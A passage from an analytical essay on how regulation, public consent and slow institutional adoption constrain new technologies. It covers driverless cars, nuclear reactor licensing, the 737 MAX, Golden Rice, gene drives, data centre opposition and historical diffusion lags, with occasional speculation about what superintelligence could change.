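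The evidence on serious injuries is much better than the evidence on deaths, because serious injuries are more common. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. At that rate, 14 million miles without such a crash are enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have fewer of them. Waymo's cars have had about three, which is 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. They have also had 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. Serious injuries can stand in for deaths, like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, and they are a good substitute because both usually have the same causes in car crashes.

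Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers have reviewed its method. It compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with fewer safety features. None of the areas gets much snow. Waymo leaves a bad crash out of the serious-injury count if the police report hasn't arrived by publication, so the latest total may be slightly low. These limitations don't come close to explaining a 95% gap.

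It is hard to know how long safety evidence stays valid. Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Some faults also stay hidden for a long time. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses.

Engineers can't prove a reactor's safety this way. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one event in 10,000 years of operation. Demonstrating that directly would take 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, and all the power reactors in the world have run for only about 20,000 in total. Engineers calculate the risk instead. If each of a plant's two cooling pumps fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both should fail together one time in 10,000.

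A reactor's safety systems often aren't independent of one another. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems at once. The Cato Institute, a think tank generally hostile to regulation, cites the fire as an example of real experience behind the rules that followed. Reviewers spend much of their time looking for such shared causes of failure, and nobody can be sure of finding them all.

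### Driverless cars, city by city

Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

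Permits explain only a small part of those years. Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars met certain conditions, so Waymo spent most of the five years between the Austin ride and the Phoenix service on engineering and its own safety checks. California is stricter. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Service in San Francisco began almost three years after Phoenix, so California's process delayed Waymo by at most about three years. The delay was probably shorter, because San Francisco is also a harder place to drive. Its human drivers have nearly four times Phoenix's rate of serious crashes per mile.

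Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received its San Francisco permission the same day as Waymo. That October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

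The car behaved as it did because its designers had not prepared for the situation, and a few million miles of good driving had not revealed the gap. Regulators could use the permit system to respond only after the accident, and they depended on the company to tell the truth about what had happened.

In late 2026 the rules still differ from state to state. No federal agency has to approve a driverless system before a company uses it, but companies must report crashes to NHTSA. Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from federal standards, and the law has long limited each maker to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. A House bill from early 2026 proposed raising that limit to 90,000. California still has its two sets of permits, and since July its police have been able to send the maker a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas used to require no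 special permit but now requires a state authorisation, which is based largely on the company vouching for its own vehicles.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can save time by relying on what a company tells them, because its engineers know the machine best and hiring equally knowledgeable staff would take years. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, shows the risk. Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did much of the certification work. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but senior FAA officials did not fully understand the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system.

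Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Regulators grounded them after the second crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

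An independent reviewer who knew how powerful MCAS had become, and that it relied on one sensor, could have found this flaw by studying the design, without data from millions of flights. The software also did what its specification required. AI is now very good at computer-checked proofs, which can show that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to check whether the specification is safe.

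### Why American reactors became slow and expensive

Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Only two reactors authorised since then, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have entered commercial operation. They cost more than $16 billion over estimate and were seven years late, according to the Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

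Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, calculated that the time from starting a reactor project to breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980, while construction time rose from 42 months to 70.

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) attributes the rise in cost to policy choices, particularly the NRC's power to demand changes to half-built plants. The NRC tightened its requirements after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Reactors then under construction cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to a 2016 estimate that Pielke cites. He says the extra cost came from physical rework, not interest.

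Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) reach a more mixed answer in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They broke down five decades of American costs by component and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants installed materials far more slowly than the industry's estimates assumed. According to MIT's summary of the study, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first.

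The two accounts overlap because some of the soft costs come from regulation. A rule that makes a crew tear out and replace a pipe, for example, also creates more engineering and supervision work. Delay from any cause adds interest. A plant that costs $10 billion to build, with the spending spread evenly and interest at 7%, comes to about $12 billion if the work takes five years and almost $16 billion if it takes 12. Regulation probably did a lot to hold plants back in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by changing in the middle of projects. Public opposition and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

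Regulation is a weaker explanation for the delay at Vogtle. The NRC took almost four years to license the two reactors, but it had finished by February 2012, before the seven-year overrun. The builders started with an incomplete design and badly made parts, and the reactor's supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. China built the same model at Sanmen under a different regulator and a government that wanted it finished, but the first unit still took over nine years, compared with a little over ten for Vogtle 3.

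China's advantage became clearer as it kept building, with experienced crews and cheap state finance. Its nuclear output has risen by almost 800% in two decades, from a very low base. South Korea's single state-owned utility built a few standard designs repeatedly, often in pairs on the same site, and its reported costs fell, though critics have questioned those figures because they came from the industry itself. Korean investigators also discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the country's apparent efficiency may have come from skipped checks. Heikkilä's (2025) thesis, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin ja -aikatauluihin*, finds that differences in regulation and building several similar units both affect cost and construction time.

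### The 18-month deadline

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees the agency can collect from applicants. It also directs the NRC to restrict design changes once construction has begun, which addresses Pielke's main complaint, and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

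The agency has since issued at least three construction permits for new kinds of power reactor:

- TerraPower's Kemmerer plant got its permit in March 2026. The review took 18 months against a scheduled 27, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.
- The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, got one in September for a small reactor at Clinch River. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) puts that review at 14 months.
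- The chemical company Dow got one in November for four small gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott, Texas, on the 18-month schedule.

The order was only partly responsible. The NRC had already been reviewing Kemmerer for a year when the president signed the order, and the head of X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, also credits reforms that Congress made over the past six years.

The 18 months also don't cover the whole process. TerraPower filed its application in March 2024, two years before it got the permit (NRC, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* describes years of preparatory work with the agency before that, and the application took more than a million staff hours. A construction permit does not allow a plant to run, so each of the three also needs an operating licence, for which the NRC will examine how the equipment works together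 and what operators do when something goes wrong.

Faster permitting has already exposed other delays. Dow has not decided whether to build its plant, which would start up early in the next decade if it goes ahead, World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports. The Tennessee Valley Authority has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will pay. TerraPower is building and expects to finish in 2030, about six years after it applied for its permit. Immediate approval from the NRC would have saved at most two of those years.

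The Department of Energy can authorise test reactors itself, and this route has been much faster. Four of these reactors achieved a sustained chain reaction by 4 July 2026. One, built by Aalo Atomics, took less than eight months from groundbreaking, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Aalo ran its reactor at essentially zero power, so the test provided a lot of evidence about controlling the chain reaction but very little about removing heat. In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies use such authorisations as evidence when they apply to build commercial plants.

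The NRC normally completes three to six new rules a year, but in May 2026 it was working on 33. It had finished five of the 27 planned under the order, and its chairman conceded that some would miss the November target, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Hearings at which the public can contest a licence often took years. Under a rule the NRC finished in October, most should take about a year, mainly because they will run alongside the technical review instead of after it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026).

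Running two steps at once adds little risk. Shorter reviews may miss more faults, but it will take a very long time to find out from operating experience. If the reforms doubled each reactor's risk of core damage from one in 10,000 a year to two in 10,000, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one such accident every 50 years instead of every 100. A decade or two of records would be too short to detect that change.

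### What a better design would change

Some designs are easier to certify because their physics rules out certain accidents. The fuel at Long Mott consists of small particles whose coatings hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. X-energy expects this to shrink the emergency planning zone around the plant from 16 kilometres to 400 metres. In a fast reactor such as Natrium, rising temperatures bend and expand the structure in ways that slow the chain reaction. A superintelligence could presumably find designs with more of these properties, write the million-hour application in days, and search for shared causes of failure more thoroughly than any human team.

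New designs are the hardest to review. An NRC official told Madison that the Natrium reactor's biggest challenge was its novelty, because the staff had to train before they knew what to ask. South Korea saved money by building the same reactor design repeatedly. An AI that improved its reactor every month would lose that advantage unless somebody made it settle on one version. AI reviewers could learn a new design quickly, but an agency would first need good reason to trust them, especially if they resembled the AI that produced the design.

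A better design makes a car more likely to pass the driving test but does not shorten the test. Even a car that never killed anyone would have to drive 275 million miles to prove from its record alone that it was as safe as human drivers. A car as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. The chance rises to 74% for a car ten times safer and 97% for a car 100 times safer.

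With 10,000 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock, the test would take only about six weeks. But it would expose people to 10,000 unproven cars without their consent, and if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die. Waymo added cars and cities gradually, so that each stage supplied evidence for the next. Simulation can replace some of the driving, to the extent that road data show the simulator gets unusual situations right.

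Tests of reactor materials are harder to speed up. A new fuel has to be left in a working reactor, sometimes for years, and may then be too radioactive to handle for years more. David Andersson, who directs a federal reactor modelling programme, has said that better simulations could shorten this process. Researchers would still have to check the simulations against measurements of irradiated fuel. Long Mott's reactors are meant to run for 60 years, and testing more samples would not directly show what 60 years of heat and radiation do to the steel. Regulators currently deal with this uncertainty by licensing a plant for a limited period and inspecting it as it ages.

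## Can the public refuse a technology that works?

Even after regulators find a product safe and useful, the people who would use it or live beside it may not want it. How much their refusal stops depends on whom the technology affects:

- **Individual refusal.** A person who turns down a vaccine stops only their own injection.
- **Local refusal.** A town that rejects a data centre or a power line also decides for the residents who wanted it. The developer can try another town.
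- **Refusal of a shared effect.** A gene drive is an engineered gene that spreads itself through a wild population, such as a region's mosquitoes. Nobody there can opt out, so a release overrides everyone who objects, and a ban overrides everyone who wanted the release.

### From a patient's consent to a village's

Medicine defines individual consent fairly exactly. A patient must be capable of deciding, understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, and agree without pressure. A trial participant can also leave at any time. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent. Consent is required even when other patients would benefit greatly.

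Collective consent is harder to define because it isn't obvious who belongs to the group or who speaks for it. If mosquitoes fly between villages, somebody has to decide whether to ask one village, the district or the neighbouring country as well, and whether a chief, a council, a referendum or a national government gives the answer.

Requiring everyone to agree would block almost everything. If each person in a village of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of saying yes, the chance that everyone says yes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a town of 10,000 it is about one in 22,000. Majority rule avoids this problem, but the people who lose the vote have not consented in the way a patient consents to treatment. In practice, collective consent means a group followed a procedure its members accept as fair, even when they dislike the result.

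### COVID-19 vaccines

About 81% of Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, 15% of adults said in December 2020 that they would definitely not get vaccinated, and 39% wanted to wait and see. A year later, the wait-and-see group had shrunk to a few per cent, but about 14% still refused.

KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022, around 60% of all adult COVID-19 deaths in that period. The figure is rough, since unvaccinated people also differed from vaccinated people in their health and in how much they avoided infection. But refusal clearly led to a great many deaths, mostly among the people who refused, and it did not stop anyone else from getting the vaccine.

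Refusing a vaccine can also endanger others. If one infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak dies out once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/*R*.

In a population without immunity, one person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others, so about 92% to 94% of people need to be immune to stop it from spreading. Measles vaccination among American children starting school fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. In 2025, two children in Texas died of measles after others had decided not to vaccinate them. The case for requiring COVID-19 vaccination to protect others was weaker, because the vaccines' protection against infection faded within months.

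### Data centres

Local refusal has become much more common in the United States in 2026, mainly against data centres used to train and run AI. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch found 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

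Estimates of outright cancellations vary widely. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the total through September at $260 billion or more, about half of it in the third quarter. For that quarter, the climate company Relae counted only 16 stopped projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and that developers withdrew the other five.

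Even Heatmap's figure is a small share of what developers want to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations equal around 9% of that value, and some of the cancelled projects will probably reappear elsewhere.

A data centre needs only one willing town. Heatmap News found that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. If each town had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, a developer who tried five towns would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that agreed. A power line needs the consent of every town on its route. If ten towns each had a 90% chance of agreeing, also independently, the chance that all ten would agree is only 35%.

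Towns do not decide independently, though. On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, passing five complete bans and 12 partial ones, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). These places were not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. But some governments now act before any developer arrives, and each wider ban leaves developers with fewer towns to try. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a county in Arkansas that suspended data centre construction through 2031 although nobody had proposed a specific project. In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium, a pause of up to a year on new projects that need more than 50 megawatts, ABC News reported.

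Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely expresses wider economic anxiety about AI. He has an interest in that explanation, but it has some support. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few Americans of any opinion live near one, and people who live far away can still worry about their electricity bills. If Amodei is right, quieter fans and cheaper power would not win many votes, because residents are using zoning decisions to express a view about AI and have few other chances to do so.

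A public vote against a project does not always stop it. In 2021, 59% of Maine's voters backed a measure to block a power line that would carry Canadian hydroelectricity to Massachusetts. The builders had already started work, and they argued in court that the state could not cancel their rights retroactively. They won, and the line opened in January 2026.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

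Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led the Golden Rice project, published the first version in 2000. It held only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice. In 2005 researchers at the seed company Syngenta replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize and reached up to 37 micrograms. Breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow, and they abandoned one promising line after it yielded poorly in the field.

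Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States judged Golden Rice safe to eat. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology, and PhilRice is the government institute that developed the Philippine variety.

In October 2022 Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia led a petition to the Supreme Court, the Inquirer reported. The court issued a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy for threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the appeals court revoked the permit. It halted commercial growing until the developers had dealt with all safety, health and legal issues, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA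 issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and no decision appears to have followed. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) gives 35 to 40 working days as the standard time for a Philippine biosafety evaluation, while the court case has lasted more than four years. Still, the country has not turned against all engineered crops. In April 2026, regulators approved a different engineered rice, high in iron and zinc, for planting.

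The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying Golden Rice comes from the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, who calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade by not adopting it. They assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s, when it contained little beta-carotene and no farmer had a suitable variety. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeding problems, more than activists, had kept farmers from growing it. Their argument does not apply to the years since 2021, when the Philippines had an approved variety.

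The objectors say that the rice could mix with traditional varieties, that its long-term effects haven't been studied well enough, and that poor children need a varied diet more than they need one added nutrient. PAN Asia Pacific calls such crops profit-driven in *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines 'inspiring'* and wants ecological farming instead. The profit charge fits Golden Rice badly, since its licence lets small farmers save and replant the seed without paying royalties. The diet argument is stronger, since vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, although it later rose to about 20%.

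Most shoppers could have chosen for themselves whether to buy the rice, because the grains are visibly yellow, but the ruling made the decision for everyone. Whether that was justified depends largely on how much the rice would spread to fields whose owners did not want it. Rice mostly pollinates itself, so cross-pollination would be rare, but seed can also get mixed in storage and trade. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which reliable information and confidence that shops would stock the rice best predicted willingness to eat it. Many of the people who would benefit most are children too young to answer a survey or join a lawsuit.

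### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Shoppers can leave yellow rice on the shelf, but nobody can avoid a gene drive in the local mosquitoes. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all of the offspring inherit it. If the copying always works, the gene does no harm to its carriers and the mosquitoes mate at random, a gene at frequency *q* in one generation reaches

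*q*′ = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

in the next. Starting from 1%, it passes 70% in seven generations and 99% in nine, which for mosquitoes takes less than a year. An ordinary gene under the same conditions would stay at 1%. Real drives would spread more slowly, because they usually burden their carriers and mosquitoes can evolve resistance.

Target Malaria, a research group with funding from the Gates Foundation, wants to use gene drives to shrink the populations of mosquitoes that carry malaria. It began work in Burkina Faso in 2012 and planned to work up to a gene drive in stages. The mosquitoes it released in 2025 were males engineered to father almost only sons. They had no gene drive, and the modification would have faded from the wild population.

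According to Target Malaria, two national agencies and an ethics committee approved the release in July 2025, and the communities at the field sites consented. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that the project's researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August. A week later the authorities sealed the laboratories, and the government soon ended the project and ordered the destruction of the remaining samples, according to APA News. Nakkazi (2025) found in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* that the halt also disrupted plans in Uganda, where scientists were working on their own modified mosquitoes.

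The government cited a lack of public support, but the decision followed a disinformation campaign, Kupferschmidt reports. The country's rulers had also taken power in a coup and held no vote on it, so it is hard to call the halt a refusal by the public. Some critics still had reasonable objections. A village can agree to a small release that fades away, but it cannot agree to a gene drive on behalf of the whole country, let alone Mali and Ghana. Local coalitions had opposed the work for years, partly because foreigners paid for it and the later stages might be irreversible.

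The halt probably caused few deaths in the short run, since the 2025 release was only a study. Recorded malaria cases in Burkina Faso fell from 10.8 million to 7.3 million that year, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*. The long-run toll could be much larger. Malaria has recently killed roughly 16,000 people a year in the country. If a gene drive could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 8,000 more deaths, mostly of young children. Nobody yet knows whether a drive would work that well outside a laboratory.

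Better designs could make consent easier to get. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues have proposed "daisy-chain" gene drives, which depend on a series of genes that run out after some generations, so the effect stays local. A superintelligence might make such a drive reliable. One district could then accept it without deciding for its neighbors, though objectors within the district would still have no way to opt out.

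### A right, or a cost that others pay

Economists often treat refusal as a delay in getting a useful product to people. On another view, consent is a right, and refusal should not be counted as a delay. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, a company that floods a valley or alters its insects without the residents' agreement makes a decision that belonged to the residents. People may have reasons that a safety review leaves out, such as distrust of the company, attachment to a place or a religious belief. They may also be wrong, but the right to refuse would be worth little if it protected only correct decisions.

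The reply is that this argument works much better for a patient than for a group. A patient who refuses surgery bears the consequences. When a court blocks a crop or a government blocks a mosquito release, the consequences also fall on people who wanted the technology and on infants, who are too young to consent. Someone who dies of malaria after a refusal has consented no more than someone injured after a release.

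Defenders of refusal can answer that the two mistakes differ, because a government can reverse a refusal the next year but may be unable to recall a gene drive. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before an irreversible step, but a later approval cannot help the people who die during the delay. The argument justifies waiting only while somebody is collecting that evidence, and in Burkina Faso the government stopped the studies that would have supplied it.

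A person's right to refuse a medicine therefore has the strongest claim to be absolute. When a technology's effects are shared, every available choice overrides somebody, so consent alone cannot settle the matter. The decision has to rest on who has the authority to make it, how well they have listened to the people affected, and how much people would lose under each choice.

### Consent to superintelligence itself

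In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which applies the idea of collective consent to the AI that would make the discoveries. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

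Superintelligence would affect even people who never used it, as a gene drive would, but on a larger scale. That is a good argument for asking the public first. The statement leaves open which public to ask, though, and how to measure strong buy-in. A majority of Americans could not consent for Indians or Nigerians, and there has never been a worldwide vote. Agreement could also be hard to interpret if AI systems had helped persuade the voters.

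Polls suggest that buy-in is a long way off in the United States. In the institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute is an interested party, but the Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the statement, found a similar mood the same year. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

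In the same Pew survey, about two thirds of Americans said AI should play at least some role in developing new medicines. Many people who are uneasy about AI may therefore accept a drug it discovers, though buying the drug would not mean they approve of the AI.

### Do clear benefits wear opposition down?

Most Americans came to accept in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought it was against God's will. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work in 1971. In July 1978, Lesley Brown gave birth to the first IVF baby, a healthy girl. Within weeks, Gallup found that about 60% of Americans approved of the procedure. By 2024, after more than ten million IVF births worldwide, 82% called it morally acceptable.

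The remaining opposition to IVF still matters. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. But by then IVF had many users willing to defend it. Patients protested, and within three weeks the legislature passed a law protecting the clinics.

Genetically modified food has not had the same success. Americans have eaten it since the 1990s, and a large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no evidence that it was riskier to eat than conventional food. Yet in a Pew survey of 20 countries and territories published in 2020, a median of 48% called it unsafe and 13% called it safe. The early crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, through cheaper weed and insect control. Shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same, perhaps slightly cheaper, so they had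 little reason to reconsider.

An obvious benefit to the user therefore helps a great deal, but it isn't always enough. The COVID-19 vaccines won over most of the people who wanted to wait and see, and almost none of the firm refusers. The vaccines' benefit, a prevented illness, is also harder to notice than a baby.

IVF could win people over gradually because couples who wanted it could go first while everyone else watched. A heart drug designed by a superintelligence would have the same advantage. A gene drive would not, because its first full release would also affect people who wanted to wait and see. Its developers could test it on a remote island, but the islanders would have to agree before anyone had seen it work.

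## How fast do institutions take up what is allowed?

Couples could choose IVF one at a time, but most new technology reaches people through organisations. A patient cannot take a heart drug that no doctor prescribes, and a household cannot use power from a reactor that no utility orders. Even when regulators have approved a product and nobody objects, hospitals, companies and government offices still have to buy it, train their staff and change how they work.

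Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's economic effects to be spread over decades because people must learn, test and reorganise to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion come next, and diffusion may require new job structures, habits and laws. Better AI research speeds up invention directly, but the later stages depend on that learning, testing and reorganising.

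Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea. Their case for slow diffusion does not depend on that doubt, because they think diffusion would be slow however fast AI methods improved.

### Where mistakes are costly

They expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. In earlier work they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because people can understand and check them.

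Their main medical example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

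This is a good reason for a hospital to try a tool on its own patients first. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, recommends comparing a diagnostic tool's real-world performance with the vendor's figures and training staff before relying on it. But hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its faults came to light, so it is weak evidence that they are slow to adopt new tools.

### Electric motors in old factories

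Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economist Paul David, who studied how American factories switched from steam to electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners who added electric motors kept the shafts and belts and used each motor to drive a group of machines, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then remove the heavy shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required. They could also alter one department without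 shutting down the rest.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

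David and Wright blame much of the delay in electrifying factories on old plants that still worked. Replacing a working plant makes sense only when the full cost of a new one falls below the running cost of the old one. If an old steam plant costs $100 a day to run, and a new electric one costs $110 a day ($75 to run and $35 to pay for the building), the owner sensibly keeps the old plant. A newcomer who has to pay for a building anyway will choose electricity, but still can't undercut the old plant.

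Other things had to change as well. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power companies, regulated by states rather than towns, could build bigger plants and connect more customers. Wages also rose sharply once mass immigration from Europe ended, and companies reorganised their workforces. Motors therefore explain only part of the surge of the 1920s. A superintelligence could have designed the single-storey factory in 1882, but factory owners would still have had working steam engines and expensive electricity.

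### Two centuries of adoption lags

Factories were not unusually slow. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention (45 years in the version published in 2010). They inferred each adoption date from the technology's growth curve in that country, which is steep soon after the technology arrives and flattens later. The lag therefore measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, and it may have taken many more years to reach most people there.

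The average lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later, a pattern that began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue forever, since the lag would eventually reach zero.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work in 2026 to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Some of their estimates are:

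| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The 4G figure exaggerates the improvement because it counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The medical figures come from only 16 to 24 countries.

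Solar power shows a bigger problem with using these lags to predict the future. For most of its 56-year lag, solar panels were too expensive to compete, and engineers were still improving them. A superintelligence might produce the cheap, mature version first, which would remove the part of the lag that came from bad early products. The part that came from slow institutions would remain, and neither study separates the two.

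### Business use of AI in 2026

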